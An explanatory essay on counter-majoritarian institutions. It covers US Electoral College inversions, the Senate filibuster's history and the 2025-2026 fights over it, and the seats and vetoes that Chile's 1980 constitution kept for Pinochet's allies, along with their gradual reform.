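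Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that redrawing the districts made little difference. They had looked at total state spending, which barely changed, and missed the shift in where the money went. Looking at the balance between the parties would not have revealed the shift either, because the old districts had underrepresented both Democratic cities and Republican suburbs, so the balance moved only slightly.

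The payments in the study made up about a fifth of state revenue, and the effect on the rest is unknown. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to the US Senate. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite one study that found large effects of Senate representation on federal spending and another that found small ones. The Senate cannot be tested in the same way, because the Constitution gives each state two senators and no court can change that.

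### Inversions with equal districts

Equal district populations do not guarantee that the side with more votes wins. Suppose three districts have 100 voters each. A party that gets 55 votes in each of two districts and 30 in the third wins two seats with 140 of the 300 votes, or 47 percent. Wodak explains in *The Democratic Imperative to Make Margins Matter* that this can happen under any district system, because a minority can be spread out so that it wins most districts narrowly and loses the others heavily.

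If the same 300 people also elected a governor, the party with 160 votes would win that race while holding only one of three seats. The legal scholar Miriam Seifter's *Countermajoritarian Legislatures* (2021), which Levitsky and Ziblatt cite on manufactured majorities, is about this kind of problem in American states. A state legislature can represent the majority less well than a governor elected statewide.

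The Electoral College has both unequal weights and this district problem. A state has as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, plus two for its senators, and Washington, DC has three. There are 538 electors in total, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The two extra electors matter most in small states, so Wyoming has more than three times as many electors per person as California. All states except Maine and Nebraska give every elector to the candidate with the most votes statewide.

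In 2000 George W. Bush won 50.005 percent of Florida's two-party vote and received all 25 of its electors. That made him president, although Al Gore had won the national popular vote by half a percentage point. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points but lost the election. She carried California by 30 points and New York by 22, but winning each by a single vote would have given her the same number of electors. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, the state that decided the election, by less than one point.

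### How likely is an inversion?

The same thing happened in 1876 and 1888. Four cases in almost two centuries could be accidents or a regular result of the system, and there have been too few elections to tell by counting. *Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2019) therefore estimates how often to expect inversions.

They treated each state's result as the sum of its usual partisan lean, a national swing that affects every state, and a swing of its own. Some versions of the model also let similar states, such as those in the same region, move together. They used past results to estimate how large these swings tend to be, then simulated 100,000 elections with each version. Each simulated election has a popular-vote winner and an Electoral College winner, so one can count how often the two differ.

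When the popular vote was within one percentage point, the baseline model produced an inversion, in which the popular-vote loser wins the presidency, 42 percent of the time for 1988–2016, 44 percent for 1872–1888 and 39 percent for 1836–1852. These rates are close to the 50 percent a coin toss would produce, so a lead that small gives a candidate little advantage. About one presidential election in eight has been that close. Larger leads reduce the risk, but in the 1988–2016 model a Democrat who wins the popular vote by three points still has a 15 percent chance of losing the presidency.

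Any single model is doubtful because there have been few past elections, so Geruso and colleagues tried about a hundred versions of their model for the modern period, including some that left out the elections in which inversions had occurred. In every version, the chance of an inversion in a race within one point was at least 40 percent.

They also tested the common explanation that small states cause inversions. When they removed the two Senate-linked electors from every state and recounted the same simulated votes, the chance of an inversion in a close race fell only from 42.4 to 41.6 percent. The change mostly affected which party benefited. Giving states electors in strict proportion to their populations would therefore make the Electoral College fairer between the parties in this period without making inversions much rarer.

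Differences in turnout can also cause inversions. A state's number of electors depends on how many people live there, including those who do not vote. After the Civil War, Southern states gained electors for their Black residents while violently preventing many of them from voting. So each Southern elector represented fewer votes, which helped the Democrats who controlled the region. According to the model, a Democrat who narrowly lost the popular vote in 1872–1888 would have won the presidency about 60 percent of the time.

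From 1988 to 2016, Republicans had the advantage instead. A Republican who narrowly lost the popular vote would have won the presidency about 65 percent of the time. Inversions in close races have been similarly frequent throughout American history, although the party that benefits has changed.

### How the partisan bias moved

One way to follow the advantage from election to election is to find the tipping-point state. If we line up the states from the winner's best to the winner's worst, this is the one that takes the winner past half of the electors. The Electoral College's bias is the difference between the margin in that state and the margin in the whole country. David Baron has calculated it for most elections since 1900:

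| Election | National popular vote | Tipping-point state | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Democrat by 0.52 | Florida | 0.53 to Republicans |
| 2004 | Republican by 2.46 | Ohio | 0.35 to Democrats |
| 2008 | Democrat by 7.27 | Iowa and Colorado | 1.97 to Democrats |
| 2012 | Democrat by 3.86 | Colorado | 1.51 to Democrats |
| 2016 | Democrat by 2.10 | Wisconsin | 2.87 to Republicans |
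| 2020 | Democrat by 4.45 | Wisconsin and Pennsylvania | 3.56 to Republicans |
| 2024 | Republican by 1.48 | Pennsylvania | 0.23 to Republicans |

The largest bias in the table is for 2020, an election without an inversion. Joe Biden won the popular vote by almost four and a half points. If the margin in every state had been 1.2 points better for Trump, he would have won a second term while losing the national vote by more than three points.

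Four years later the bias was almost gone. Split Ticket's *What Was the 2024 Congressional Popular Vote?* (2025) attributes this to Republicans gaining many of their new voters in the largest states and in dense cities, where extra votes did little to win electors. The party's advantage in the House had also reversed. The district that decided control of the House in 2024 was 1.1 points more Democratic than the country, after an adjustment for races in which one party had no candidate.

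The rules were the same in both elections, so another shift in where each party finds its voters could bring the bias back.

### What is entrenched

Levitsky and Ziblatt describe the Senate and the Electoral College as "entrenched" in the Constitution. In their 2026 article, they also warn of institutions that entrench authoritarian minorities. Recent elections are better evidence that the rules are entrenched than that authoritarian minorities are.

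The rules are very hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of 38 states, so 13 can block it, and the 13 smallest have 4.4 percent of the population. The Constitution also forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

Public opinion has done little to change the Electoral College. Geruso and colleagues note that at least half of Americans wanted to replace it with a national popular vote in all but one of the years Gallup asked between 1967 and 2019. Members of Congress have proposed more than a hundred amendments without success. In 2012 a majority of Republicans favored the change, but their support fell sharply after Trump won in 2016 while losing the popular vote. A voting rule is easiest to reform when nobody knows whom it will help, so an inversion like this one makes reform harder by showing which party benefits.

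Some states have tried to get around the amendment process through the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Members promise to give their electors to the winner of the national vote once they together have the 270 electors needed to decide an election. By 2020 they had 196. The compact could end inversions without a constitutional amendment, which would need the consent of 38 states.

The Republican Party's hold on power has been much less secure than the rules. Trump lost in 2020, then won the popular vote in 2024 with 77.3 million votes to Kamala Harris's 75.0 million, according to Brookings' *What the nation told us in 2024 state by state*. His 49.9 percent share was just short of a majority. But Levitsky and Ziblatt's standard is that the candidate with the most votes should win, so the 2024 presidential result was not minority rule.

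Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats gained seven Senate seats, for a total of at least 54, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats by an Associated Press estimate. *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists Kansas, Iowa and Maine among the Senate gains. All three are among the 26 smallest states, and Kansas had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. Because Republicans can lose in such states, they are not guaranteed a Senate majority.

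The conservative Claremont Review of Books had made a similar point before these elections. Its review of *Tyranny of the Minority* said that Levitsky and Ziblatt "exaggerate" Republican success to strengthen their case. It noted that there were 26 Republican and 24 Democratic governors, the same as in 2002. It also noted that since 2000 each party had controlled the Senate for six terms, while Republicans had controlled the House for eight and Democrats for four. The review argued that the parties' fortunes simply rise and fall.

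These counts are good evidence that neither party is locked into power, but weaker evidence that the system is fair, because they leave out how many votes each party won. If one party wins more votes in most elections but the two parties hold the Senate equally often, the equal split is itself a sign of bias. Similarly, the 2026 result shows that Democrats can win the Senate, but not how large a national lead they need to do it.

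A short period of minority rule can also have lasting effects. Trump won the 2016 election with fewer votes than Clinton and appointed three Supreme Court justices during that term. Justices hold office for life, so they stay on the court even if the other party wins later elections.

The Democrats' victory also does not give them control over the rules that Levitsky and Ziblatt criticize. Proposing a constitutional amendment takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone votes. The Democrats have 54 senators, which is also fewer than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

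### Equal representation as a good-faith choice

Meyer-Resende's objection is more basic and does not depend on who won recent elections. He argues that a democracy may choose in good faith to have plurality elections, or a federal upper house with equal seats for each state. He would judge a country by widely accepted legal standards: meaningful participation, free and fair elections that give the winners real power, strong rights and the rule of law.

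Equal representation of states is the clearest case for Moran's view. States may reasonably refuse to join a federation if its largest members can outvote them on everything. Moran cites research finding that malapportionment can help a country become democratic by reassuring groups whose agreement is needed. Someone who knew only that each state has two seats in a country's upper house could not tell whether this protects a small nation within the federation or gives one party a lasting advantage.

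Levitsky and Ziblatt, who also reject strict "vote majoritarianism", reply that they are concerned with "extreme federal malapportionment". This narrows the disagreement considerably, but they leave open how much malapportionment is extreme. Eight of the chambers in Moran's comparison have a higher index than the US Senate.

Levitsky and Ziblatt defend their criticism of plurality elections more firmly. They estimate that at most about a third of voters in Western Europe and North America support far-right nationalist parties. Under proportional representation, such a party usually needs partners to govern. Under plurality rules with two main parties, it can take over one of them and then win power alone, which Levitsky and Ziblatt think happened in the United States in 2016 and 2024. They acknowledge that proportional representation does not keep these parties out of government. Giorgia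 Meloni's Brothers of Italy has led Italy's government since 2022, though it has had to share power with coalition partners.

Their argument about plurality rules depends partly on a judgment about which parties ought to be contained, and someone who rejects that judgment could still accept their case against inversions. Meyer-Resende's standards also give that case some support. He wants elections to give real power to the winners, and it is hard to see how an election does this when the candidate with fewer votes takes office.

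A compromise made in good faith is also not necessarily one that people would make today. Malapportionment tends to grow as populations shift, as Moran notes, so a fair compromise can become much less equal. Other democracies have ended such arrangements. In 1952 Norway abolished its Peasant Clause, which had overrepresented rural areas in parliament, and in 1994 Argentina gave up its electoral college.

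## A supermajority for ordinary laws: the US Senate filibuster

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the US Senate, but the Senate usually has to end debate before the final vote, which takes 60 of the 100 senators. Any 41 senators can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support. The extra weight of small states affects who wins a Senate majority, and the filibuster then limits what that majority can do.

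The Constitution does not mention the filibuster. Huq (2023), a law professor who reviewed *Tyranny of the Minority*, lists it among the features of American government that emerged later but became so entrenched that people often mistake them for parts of the Constitution.

### How unlimited debate became a 60-vote rule

For more than a century, the Senate had no procedure for a majority to end debate and force a vote. As early as 1789, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, a Pennsylvania senator complained that the Virginians planned "to talk away the time" so that a bill could not pass. When Henry Clay threatened to limit debate in 1841, other senators warned of even longer filibusters against the new limit. Because debate on such a limit was also unlimited, a minority could protect its power to obstruct.

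The Senate adopted a limit on debate in March 1917, after 11 senators had blocked the arming of merchant ships and provoked a public backlash, as Constitution Daily recounts. The new Rule XXII let two-thirds of the senators voting end debate, a step called cloture. The Senate first used cloture in 1919, on the Treaty of Versailles, but succeeded in invoking it only five times in the next four decades.

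The threshold has changed several times since then. The political scientist Gregory Wawro (2010) described the changes in testimony to a Senate committee. For a Senate of 100 members, they work out as follows:

| Period | Share needed to end debate | Votes needed if all 100 vote | Votes needed if only 80 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–1949 | Two-thirds of those voting | 67 | 54 |
| 1949–1959 | Two-thirds of all senators | 67 | 67 |
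| 1959–1975 | Two-thirds of those voting | 67 | 54 |
| Since 1975 | Three-fifths of all senators | 60 | 60 |

The 1975 reform made cloture easier when nearly all senators vote and harder when many are absent. Opponents no longer have to turn up, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against ending debate. The sponsors, Walter Mondale and James Pearson, had proposed three-fifths of those voting, according to Legislative Procedure's *Senators Nuked the Filibuster in 1975. Then They Changed Their Minds*. A majority first backed a precedent that would have let a simple majority end debate on the rules, then reversed it and accepted the compromise.

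Filibustering has also become much easier. Bloch Rubin (2024) explains in *Filibuster Reform* that threatening one is now enough to make Senate leaders move on to other business, so opponents rarely need to give long speeches.

Some decisions don't need 60 votes. Congress can pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation. The Byrd rule keeps out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the Senate parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, judges which provisions qualify. Dorf (2026) points out in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* that even a repeal of the president's tariff powers might fail this test. In 2013, Democrats lowered the threshold to a simple majority for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, and Republicans removed that exception in 2017.

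### The smallest group that can block a bill

Both senators from each of the 20 smallest states, plus one from the 21st, would make up the 41 needed to block a bill. Those 21 states have about 11 percent of the country's population, according to a calculation by Gréta Bedekovics of the Center for American Progress, cited in Michigan Public's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). With equal turnout and narrow two-candidate races, less than 6 percent of the country's voters could elect all 41.

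Actual blocking groups represent many more people. The Democrats who filibustered in 2025 and 2026, for example, included the senators from California, New York and Illinois. Because seats do not follow population, a filibuster can stop a bill whose supporters represent fewer people than its opponents. Bloch Rubin mentions a proposal to let senators filibuster only if they together represent a majority of the population. That would turn the filibuster into a check on malapportionment, but the present rule depends only on the number of senators.

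### Anti-lynching and civil rights bills

In January 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime. Southern Democrats filibustered it in the Senate until its supporters gave up. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, but neither passed the Senate. Southern senators also filibustered bills against poll taxes, the fees that kept many poor and Black citizens from voting. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke for more than 24 hours against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, but the bill passed. The Senate did not overcome a filibuster to pass a major civil rights bill until 1964, and Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

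In these decades, the filibuster protected a minority of senators from states that kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Its defenders often say that it protects minorities, but those citizens had no senators of their own to use it for them, and they needed new laws, which a high threshold makes harder to pass. Bills to protect voting rights would also have changed the electorate that chose the Southern senators, so blocking these bills helped those senators keep their seats.

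The rule was also difficult to change. The 1949 compromise let the Senate end debate on most matters, but for the next ten years no number of votes could stop a filibuster against a motion to take up a rule change. From 1953 to 1975, senators frustrated by the blocking of civil rights and social legislation proposed reforms at the start of every new Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress*.

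Wawro testified that filibusters were infrequent between 1917 and 1975 and that senators could generally reach the compromises needed to get their work done. The Senate could therefore function tolerably well while one group of citizens went without federal protection for decades. Counting how often senators use a veto would miss most of that harm.

### The case for keeping it

Supporters argue that the need for 60 votes forces the parties to compromise, since one party rarely has that many seats. The dispute over funding immigration enforcement in early 2026 partly supports this argument but also shows its limits. After federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota, Senate Democrats refused to fund two immigration agencies without reforms such as body cameras. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes those agencies, shut down on February 14, and airport security workers,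 who had nothing to do with the dispute, went weeks without pay. In late March the Senate unanimously agreed to fund the rest of the department, a concession that Michigan Public attributes to the filibuster. But the House passed a different bill, the shutdown continued into April, and Republicans turned to reconciliation to fund the two agencies without Democratic votes.

A filibuster usually leaves existing law in force, but on a spending bill it can close part of the government, which gives the minority more bargaining power and does more damage if bargaining fails. A minority can also withhold votes on one bill to gain leverage on another. By June 2026, to counter President Trump, Democrats were blocking even bills with support from both parties, according to KSAT's *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach* (2026).

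Another defense is that the filibuster protects whichever party is out of power. Without it, each new majority could repeal the last one's laws and pass its own. The Democratic senator John Fetterman warned in 2026 that without the filibuster, Republicans could "fundamentally change the entire government and country" (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). President Trump, in turn, warned Republicans that Democrats would abolish the filibuster themselves, then admit Washington, DC and Puerto Rico as states that elect only Democrats, according to a Fox News report quoted in *Trump Warns He’ll Be ‘Last Republican President’* (Goddard, 2026).

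Admitting new states takes only an ordinary law, but it would permanently change the Senate and the Electoral College. Laws that admit states fall where the domains of Levitsky and Ziblatt's test overlap, as do laws about voting. The filibuster's 60-vote threshold has blocked voting bills from both parties. In 2022 it stopped a Democratic bill to expand access to voting, which Republicans opposed. In 2026 it stopped the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill that would tighten access by requiring proof of citizenship to register and identification to vote.

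The filibuster might also let a minority show how strongly it objects, which a simple vote count does not. Bloch Rubin notes that this works only if filibustering takes substantial effort. When a threat is enough, senators can block bills they only mildly dislike. Republican senator Mike Lee wants to bring back the "talking filibuster", which would make opponents hold the floor for hours. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, replied that this could tie up the chamber "indefinitely", according to Bloomberg Government's *Thune Eschews Filibuster Changes Sought by GOP Hardliners* (2026). A long debate also takes up time that the majority could spend on other bills.

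### Countries that dropped similar devices

Most democracies do not require a supermajority to pass ordinary laws. Levitsky and Ziblatt report that Britain, France, Canada and Australia adopted rules that let a simple majority end parliamentary debate. In 1992, Finland's parliament abolished a rule that had let one-third of its members postpone an ordinary law until after the next election.

None of these democracies collapsed. In 2024 Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Finland 100 out of 100 and Britain more than 90. The United States' score had fallen from 94 in 2010 to 83. Opponents of earlier reforms had often predicted disaster. When Britain ended the House of Lords' veto over legislation in 1911, Lord Lansdowne said that neither the Crown, the Church nor political liberty would be safe.

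These cases count strongly against the claim that a stable democracy needs a supermajority for ordinary laws. They are weaker evidence that abolishing one improves a democracy, because the countries differ in many other ways. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves credit the success of Finland and its neighbors partly to proportional representation, independent courts and high barriers to constitutional change. A governing majority in Finland usually consists of several parties that together won most of the votes, while a US Senate majority may represent less than half of the population. But without the filibuster, an American bill would still have to pass the House and survive a possible presidential veto.

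The House of Representatives ended its filibuster in the late nineteenth century and now passes bills by simple majority. Bloch Rubin observes that such reforms have tended to move power from individual members to party leaders, and expects the same in the Senate. Ending the Senate filibuster could therefore strengthen the majority party without giving each of its senators more influence.

### How much the filibuster blocks

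Many politicians blame the filibuster for most of what Congress fails to do. To test this, Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, tracked 284 priorities of congressional majority parties from 1985 to 2020. They took the priorities from party leaders' opening speeches and from the bill numbers leaders reserve for their main proposals. They then used news coverage to judge whether the party got most, some or none of what it wanted on each priority, and where each failed proposal had stopped.

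Their results separate unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and both houses, from divided government:

| | Unified government (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Party got most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Party got some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Party got nothing | 43% | 51% |
| Share of failures due to the filibuster | Just over 33% | Just under 20% |

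Under unified government, about 30 of the 69 priorities failed. The filibuster stopped about 10, or roughly one in seven of the 69. The other 20 or so failed because members of the majority party could not agree. In 2017, for example, Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The final attempt lost 49 to 51 when three Republicans opposed it.

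Curry and Lee also found no rise over time in the share of majority-party failures due to the filibuster, even though the parties had moved further apart. In the last four years of the study, none were. They conclude that abolishing the filibuster would help a party with unified control pass some of its program, but less than reformers expect.

The study probably understates the filibuster's influence, though it is hard to say by how much. It counted proposals that leaders openly dropped for lack of 60 votes. But leaders may leave a proposal off their agenda if they know it cannot get enough votes, and it would then not appear among the 284. A bill that the majority weakened to win over the other party counts as a partial success, even if the filibuster forced the change. Party members also have less reason to settle their differences over a bill they expect to fail anyway.

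The two kinds of failure also differ in what they mean for majority rule. When a party cannot agree on a health care bill, there may be no majority for any version of it. But when 45 senators block a bill that 55 support, the majority loses. The findings show that this happens less often than many people think, but that does not make it easier to justify when it does.

### A rule that majorities can change

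Under the Senate's formal rules, removing the filibuster takes more votes than overcoming one. Ending debate on a rules change requires two-thirds of the senators voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975*. If all 100 senators vote, that is 67 votes, compared with the 60 needed to end debate on a bill.

In practice, 51 votes are enough, because a majority can reinterpret Rule XXII without amending it. A senator claims that a simple majority can end debate on some kind of business. The presiding officer rejects the claim as contrary to the written rule. The Senate then votes by simple majority to overturn that decision, and the new interpretation becomes precedent. Senators call this the "nuclear option". Both parties have used it for nominations, which now need only a simple majority.

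The filibuster is a supermajority rule that a simple majority can remove. Barberà and Jackson's model suggests that such a rule should not last if most members would do better under a lower threshold. Yet no Senate majority has abolished the filibuster for legislation.

Senate majorities keep the filibuster partly because senators expect to be in the minority again. It can also spare moderate members of the majority party from choosing between their party and voters who dislike a bill, if the bill needs 60 votes and cannot get them. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* points out that when 51 votes are enough, these members often cast the deciding votes on controversial bills. The minority, in turn, may hold back from a filibuster that would provoke the majority into changing the rule.

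Bloch Rubin concludes that senators who filibuster have the tacit consent of a Senate majority. This makes the filibuster much less entrenched than the equal representation of states, which no majority in Congress can remove. But a small group inside the majority can preserve the minority's veto even over bills that the whole majority supports. In January 2022, all 50 members of the Democratic caucus supported a voting rights bill, and Vice President Kamala Harris could have broken a tie in its favor. The bill failed because two of the 50 refused to suspend the filibuster.

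### Pressure to end it in 2025 and 2026

President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster during the government shutdown of late 2025, and again in 2026 to pass the SAVE America Act. Thune refused. "We don't have the votes for it," he told Fox News in March, according to Michigan Public.

The November elections reversed the parties' positions. Democrats will have 56 seats when the new Senate meets in January 2027, counting two independents and a late victory in Alaska, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* They will need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. James Talarico, an incoming senator from Texas, wants to abolish it and calls it a "Jim Crow relic", a reference to the era of legal segregation, according to Mathis (2026), in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*

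Chris Van Hollen of Maryland ran for Democratic leader on a promise to end the filibuster, which he called "anti-democratic", but lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on December 1. Schumer has not taken a public position. He said the caucus would discuss the matter "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

Republican Vice President JD Vance would break a tie, so Democrats need 51 votes of their own to abolish the filibuster and can lose only five. Four members of the caucus, including Fetterman, have publicly opposed abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Narrower changes, such as a talking filibuster or exceptions for particular kinds of laws, have more support.

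Trump can also veto whatever Democrats pass until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators if everyone votes. Abolishing the filibuster would make an immediate difference mainly to bills that Trump would accept but most Senate Republicans would not. Dorf notes that Trump has offered to work with Democrats on one possible example, a 10 percent cap on credit card interest rates. For most other legislation, the first party to benefit would be whichever wins both Congress and the presidency in 2028.

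## Seats and vetoes kept by outgoing rulers: Chile and Thailand

General Augusto Pinochet's military government ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990 and wrote the constitution under which it later gave up power. Voters approved it in a 1980 plebiscite while the government banned political parties and censored the press. The constitution eventually let Chileans elect a president and most of Congress, but it gave Pinochet's allies enough seats and vetoes to stop the winners from changing much. The winners could abolish most of these seats and vetoes only with votes from the side they protected, whereas a simple majority of US senators can abolish the filibuster.

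Other outgoing rulers have done the same. Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* uses data going back to 1800 to document how authoritarian elites write protections for themselves into the constitutions of the democracies that follow. These protections include electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunity and supermajority thresholds for change.

### What the 1980 constitution protected

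The original Senate had 26 elected members, two from each of 13 regions, and nine appointed members. The Supreme Court chose three, the president two, and the National Security Council chose four former commanders from the armed forces and the national police. Serving commanders held four of the council's seven seats. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, point out that giving each region two senators also favored rural voters, whom the regime expected to be conservative. The region around Santiago, with about 40 percent of the population, had as many senators as a region with about 120,000 people.

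Elections used two-seat districts. Every party or coalition ran a list of two candidates, and the leading list won both seats only if it had at least twice as many votes as the next. With two lists competing, just over a third of the vote was therefore enough to win half the seats. According to Country Studies' *The Electoral System*, the designers wanted to turn about 40 percent of the vote, roughly Pinochet's support, into a majority of seats. They expected the opposition to split into competing lists.

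The opposition stayed united but still lost seats because of the rule. In western Santiago in 1989, its two Senate candidates each won about 31 percent of the vote, while the two candidates on the right won 17 and 15 percent. The opposition list fell just short of double the other list's total, so the second seat went to Jaime Guzmán, who had helped draft the constitution and had won 17 percent. Ricardo Lagos, a future president, lost to him despite winning almost twice as many votes.

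The constitution also placed subjects such as education and elections under "organic constitutional laws", which took a supermajority to change. The junta of four commanders could pass these laws by itself while it governed. It published the organic law on education, the *Ley Orgánica Constitucional de Enseñanza* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional, 1990), on March 10, 1990, the day before Pinochet handed over the presidency. The new Congress then needed a supermajority to amend the law, even though no elected body had passed it.

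At least one of the constitution's drafters had objected to this approach. *Proyecto de reforma constitucional* (Elizalde, Castro González et al., 2022) quotes the minutes of a 1978 meeting at which Juan de Dios Carmona argued that a proper democracy should be based on majorities, not minorities.

Amending the constitution was even harder. Chile's 1925 constitution had required a majority of the members of both houses. The 1980 constitution required three-fifths, or two-thirds for some chapters, and changes to the most protected chapters also needed the approval of two successive Congresses.

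### The bargain of 1989

In October 1988, 55 percent of voters rejected another eight years of Pinochet in a plebiscite that his own constitution required. The Concertación, the center-left opposition coalition, could expect to win the elections due in December 1989, but it would then face the new amendment rule. Until Congress returned, an amendment needed only the junta's approval and a plebiscite, so the opposition had good reason to negotiate early.

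The Concertación and National Renewal, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties, proposed abolishing almost all the appointed seats. The government refused but agreed to raise the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, which diluted the influence of the nine appointed ones. The final package lowered the threshold for organic laws from three-fifths to four-sevenths of all members and dropped the requirement that two successive Congresses approve certain constitutional amendments. In exchange, amending the most protected chapters now required a two-thirds vote, and the armed forces' rules on promotion and training became an organic law.

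The package also closed a loophole in the amendment rules. The 1980 text had not applied its strictest requirements to the chapter on amendments, so a future Congress might have relaxed those requirements first and then changed the chapters they protected. After 1989, changing the amendment chapter also required a two-thirds majority.

Heiss and Navia, in *You Win Some, You Lose Some*, stress that the opposition could accept or reject the government's final proposal but could not modify it. In July 1989, 85.7 percent of voters approved the package, according to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*. They chose between the old text and a somewhat better one, but the result gave Pinochet's constitution a popular approval that the 1980 plebiscite had not given it.

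### How the devices worked together

The Concertación's candidate, Patricio Aylwin, won the presidency in December 1989 with 55.2 percent of the vote. The coalition won 50.5 percent of the Senate vote and 22 of the 38 elected seats. The right won the other 16, and the nine appointed senators raised its total to 25 of 47. Levitsky and Ziblatt pair the 55 percent with the Senate result and count 39 elected seats.

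The table shows how many votes different decisions needed in that Senate, and how many they would have needed if all its members had been elected.

| Decision | Votes needed of 47 | Coalition's shortfall with 22 seats | Votes needed of 38 | Coalition's shortfall with 22 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law, if all vote | 24 | 2 | 20 | none |
| Organic law (four-sevenths) | 27 | 5 | 22 | none |
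| Amendment (three-fifths) | 29 | 7 | 23 | 1 |
| Amendment of protected chapters (two-thirds) | 32 | 10 | 26 | 4 |

The coalition would have had exactly enough Senate votes to rewrite the organic laws if there had been no appointed senators, but with them it could not pass even an ordinary law without votes from outside the coalition. The two-seat districts mattered less in this first Senate election, since the coalition won a larger share of the elected seats than of the votes. But the districts made supermajorities hard to reach, because it was very hard for either side to win much more than half of the elected seats.

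The resulting minority rule lasted well beyond one election. According to the ACE Project, the Concertación won the most votes in every presidential and congressional election from 1989 to 2000 but never controlled the Senate.

It is harder to say how much the vetoes changed policy. Montes and Vial argue that Aylwin's coalition wanted to keep inflation low and investors confident, so it did not entirely mind having a Senate it could blame for delays in meeting expensive social demands. The government may have been in no hurry to adopt some of the policies the Senate seemed to block.

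### Thirty-three years of reform

| Device | What replaced it | Year | Years after the return to elected government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators | A fully elected Senate | 2005 | 15 |
| Two-seat districts | Proportional representation in larger districts | 2015 | 25 |
| Three-fifths or two-thirds for amendments | Four-sevenths for all amendments | 2022 | 32 |
| Four-sevenths for organic laws | A majority of all members | 2023 | 33 |

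At least four attempts to remove these and similar devices failed during the 1990s for lack of votes from the right. The right did accept reforms that helped it. In 1991, for example, it supported elected municipal councils, because otherwise a Concertación president would have appointed more than 300 mayors.

The appointed senators similarly became a problem for the right. Presidents from the Concertación chose two of the nine and influenced the bodies that chose the others. Former presidents also received Senate seats for life, a rule that had given Pinochet a seat but now gave seats to his opponents. Montes and Vial conclude that by 2005 the right had more interest than anyone else in abolishing the system it had created. Fuentes (2015), in *Shifting the Status Quo*, likewise attributes the right's agreement to short-term strategic calculation. The BBC reported that Congress ratified the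 reform in August 2005 by 150 votes to 3. The reform also let presidents dismiss military commanders.

The right had defended appointed senators for fifteen years and gave them up when they began to help the other side, so that margin does not mean that almost nobody had wanted them. A supermajority rule for change can thus keep an unfair arrangement in place for as long as it disadvantages the same people.

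The two-seat districts survived the 2005 reform. Vergara, in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution*, argues that President Lagos kept them because they had come to benefit his coalition, the Concertación. Montes and Vial put more weight on resistance from the right, but agree that the Concertación had little incentive to adopt a proportional system that would cost it seats. The districts kept out smaller parties, including the Communists, and neither large coalition needed to worry much about those parties.

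Replacing the districts required the votes of three-fifths of all senators, or 23 of 38. In January 2015 the Senate voted 24 to 3 for the change, with three center-right senators in favor, according to the Associated Press's *Chile's Senate votes to end dictatorship-era electoral system* (2015). Without those three, the bill would have had 21 votes and failed, even with only a handful of senators against it.

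Chile lowered its voting thresholds last. Diario Oficial's *Modifica quórums de reforma de la Constitución Política de la República* (2022) set a single four-sevenths rule for constitutional amendments in August 2022. Organic laws then needed as many votes as amendments, which Libertad y Desarrollo's *Materias contempladas en la Propuesta Constitucional* (2023) calls illogical. Congress soon lowered the threshold for organic laws to a majority of all members. In today's 50-seat Senate, an amendment needs 29 votes, so 22 senators can block one, compared with 17 under a two-thirds rule.

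### Two rejected drafts

Montes and Vial wrote in 2005 that no main political force in Chile wanted a new constitution. Mass protests in October 2019 changed that, and a year later 78 percent of voters chose to replace the 1980 constitution.

An elected convention of 155 members wrote the first draft. Each provision needed a two-thirds vote, which many politicians on the right had wanted as protection. But the right won only 37 seats, well short of the third it needed to block a provision. Left-wing parties and independents had to agree with one another to reach two-thirds, but they could ignore the right. In September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected their draft.

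The second attempt began with a commission of 24 experts, half chosen by each house of Congress. An elected council could then amend the commission's draft by a three-fifths vote. This time right-wing parties won 34 of the council's 51 seats, more than three-fifths, so the left could not block their changes. In December 2023, 56 percent of voters rejected the amended draft too.

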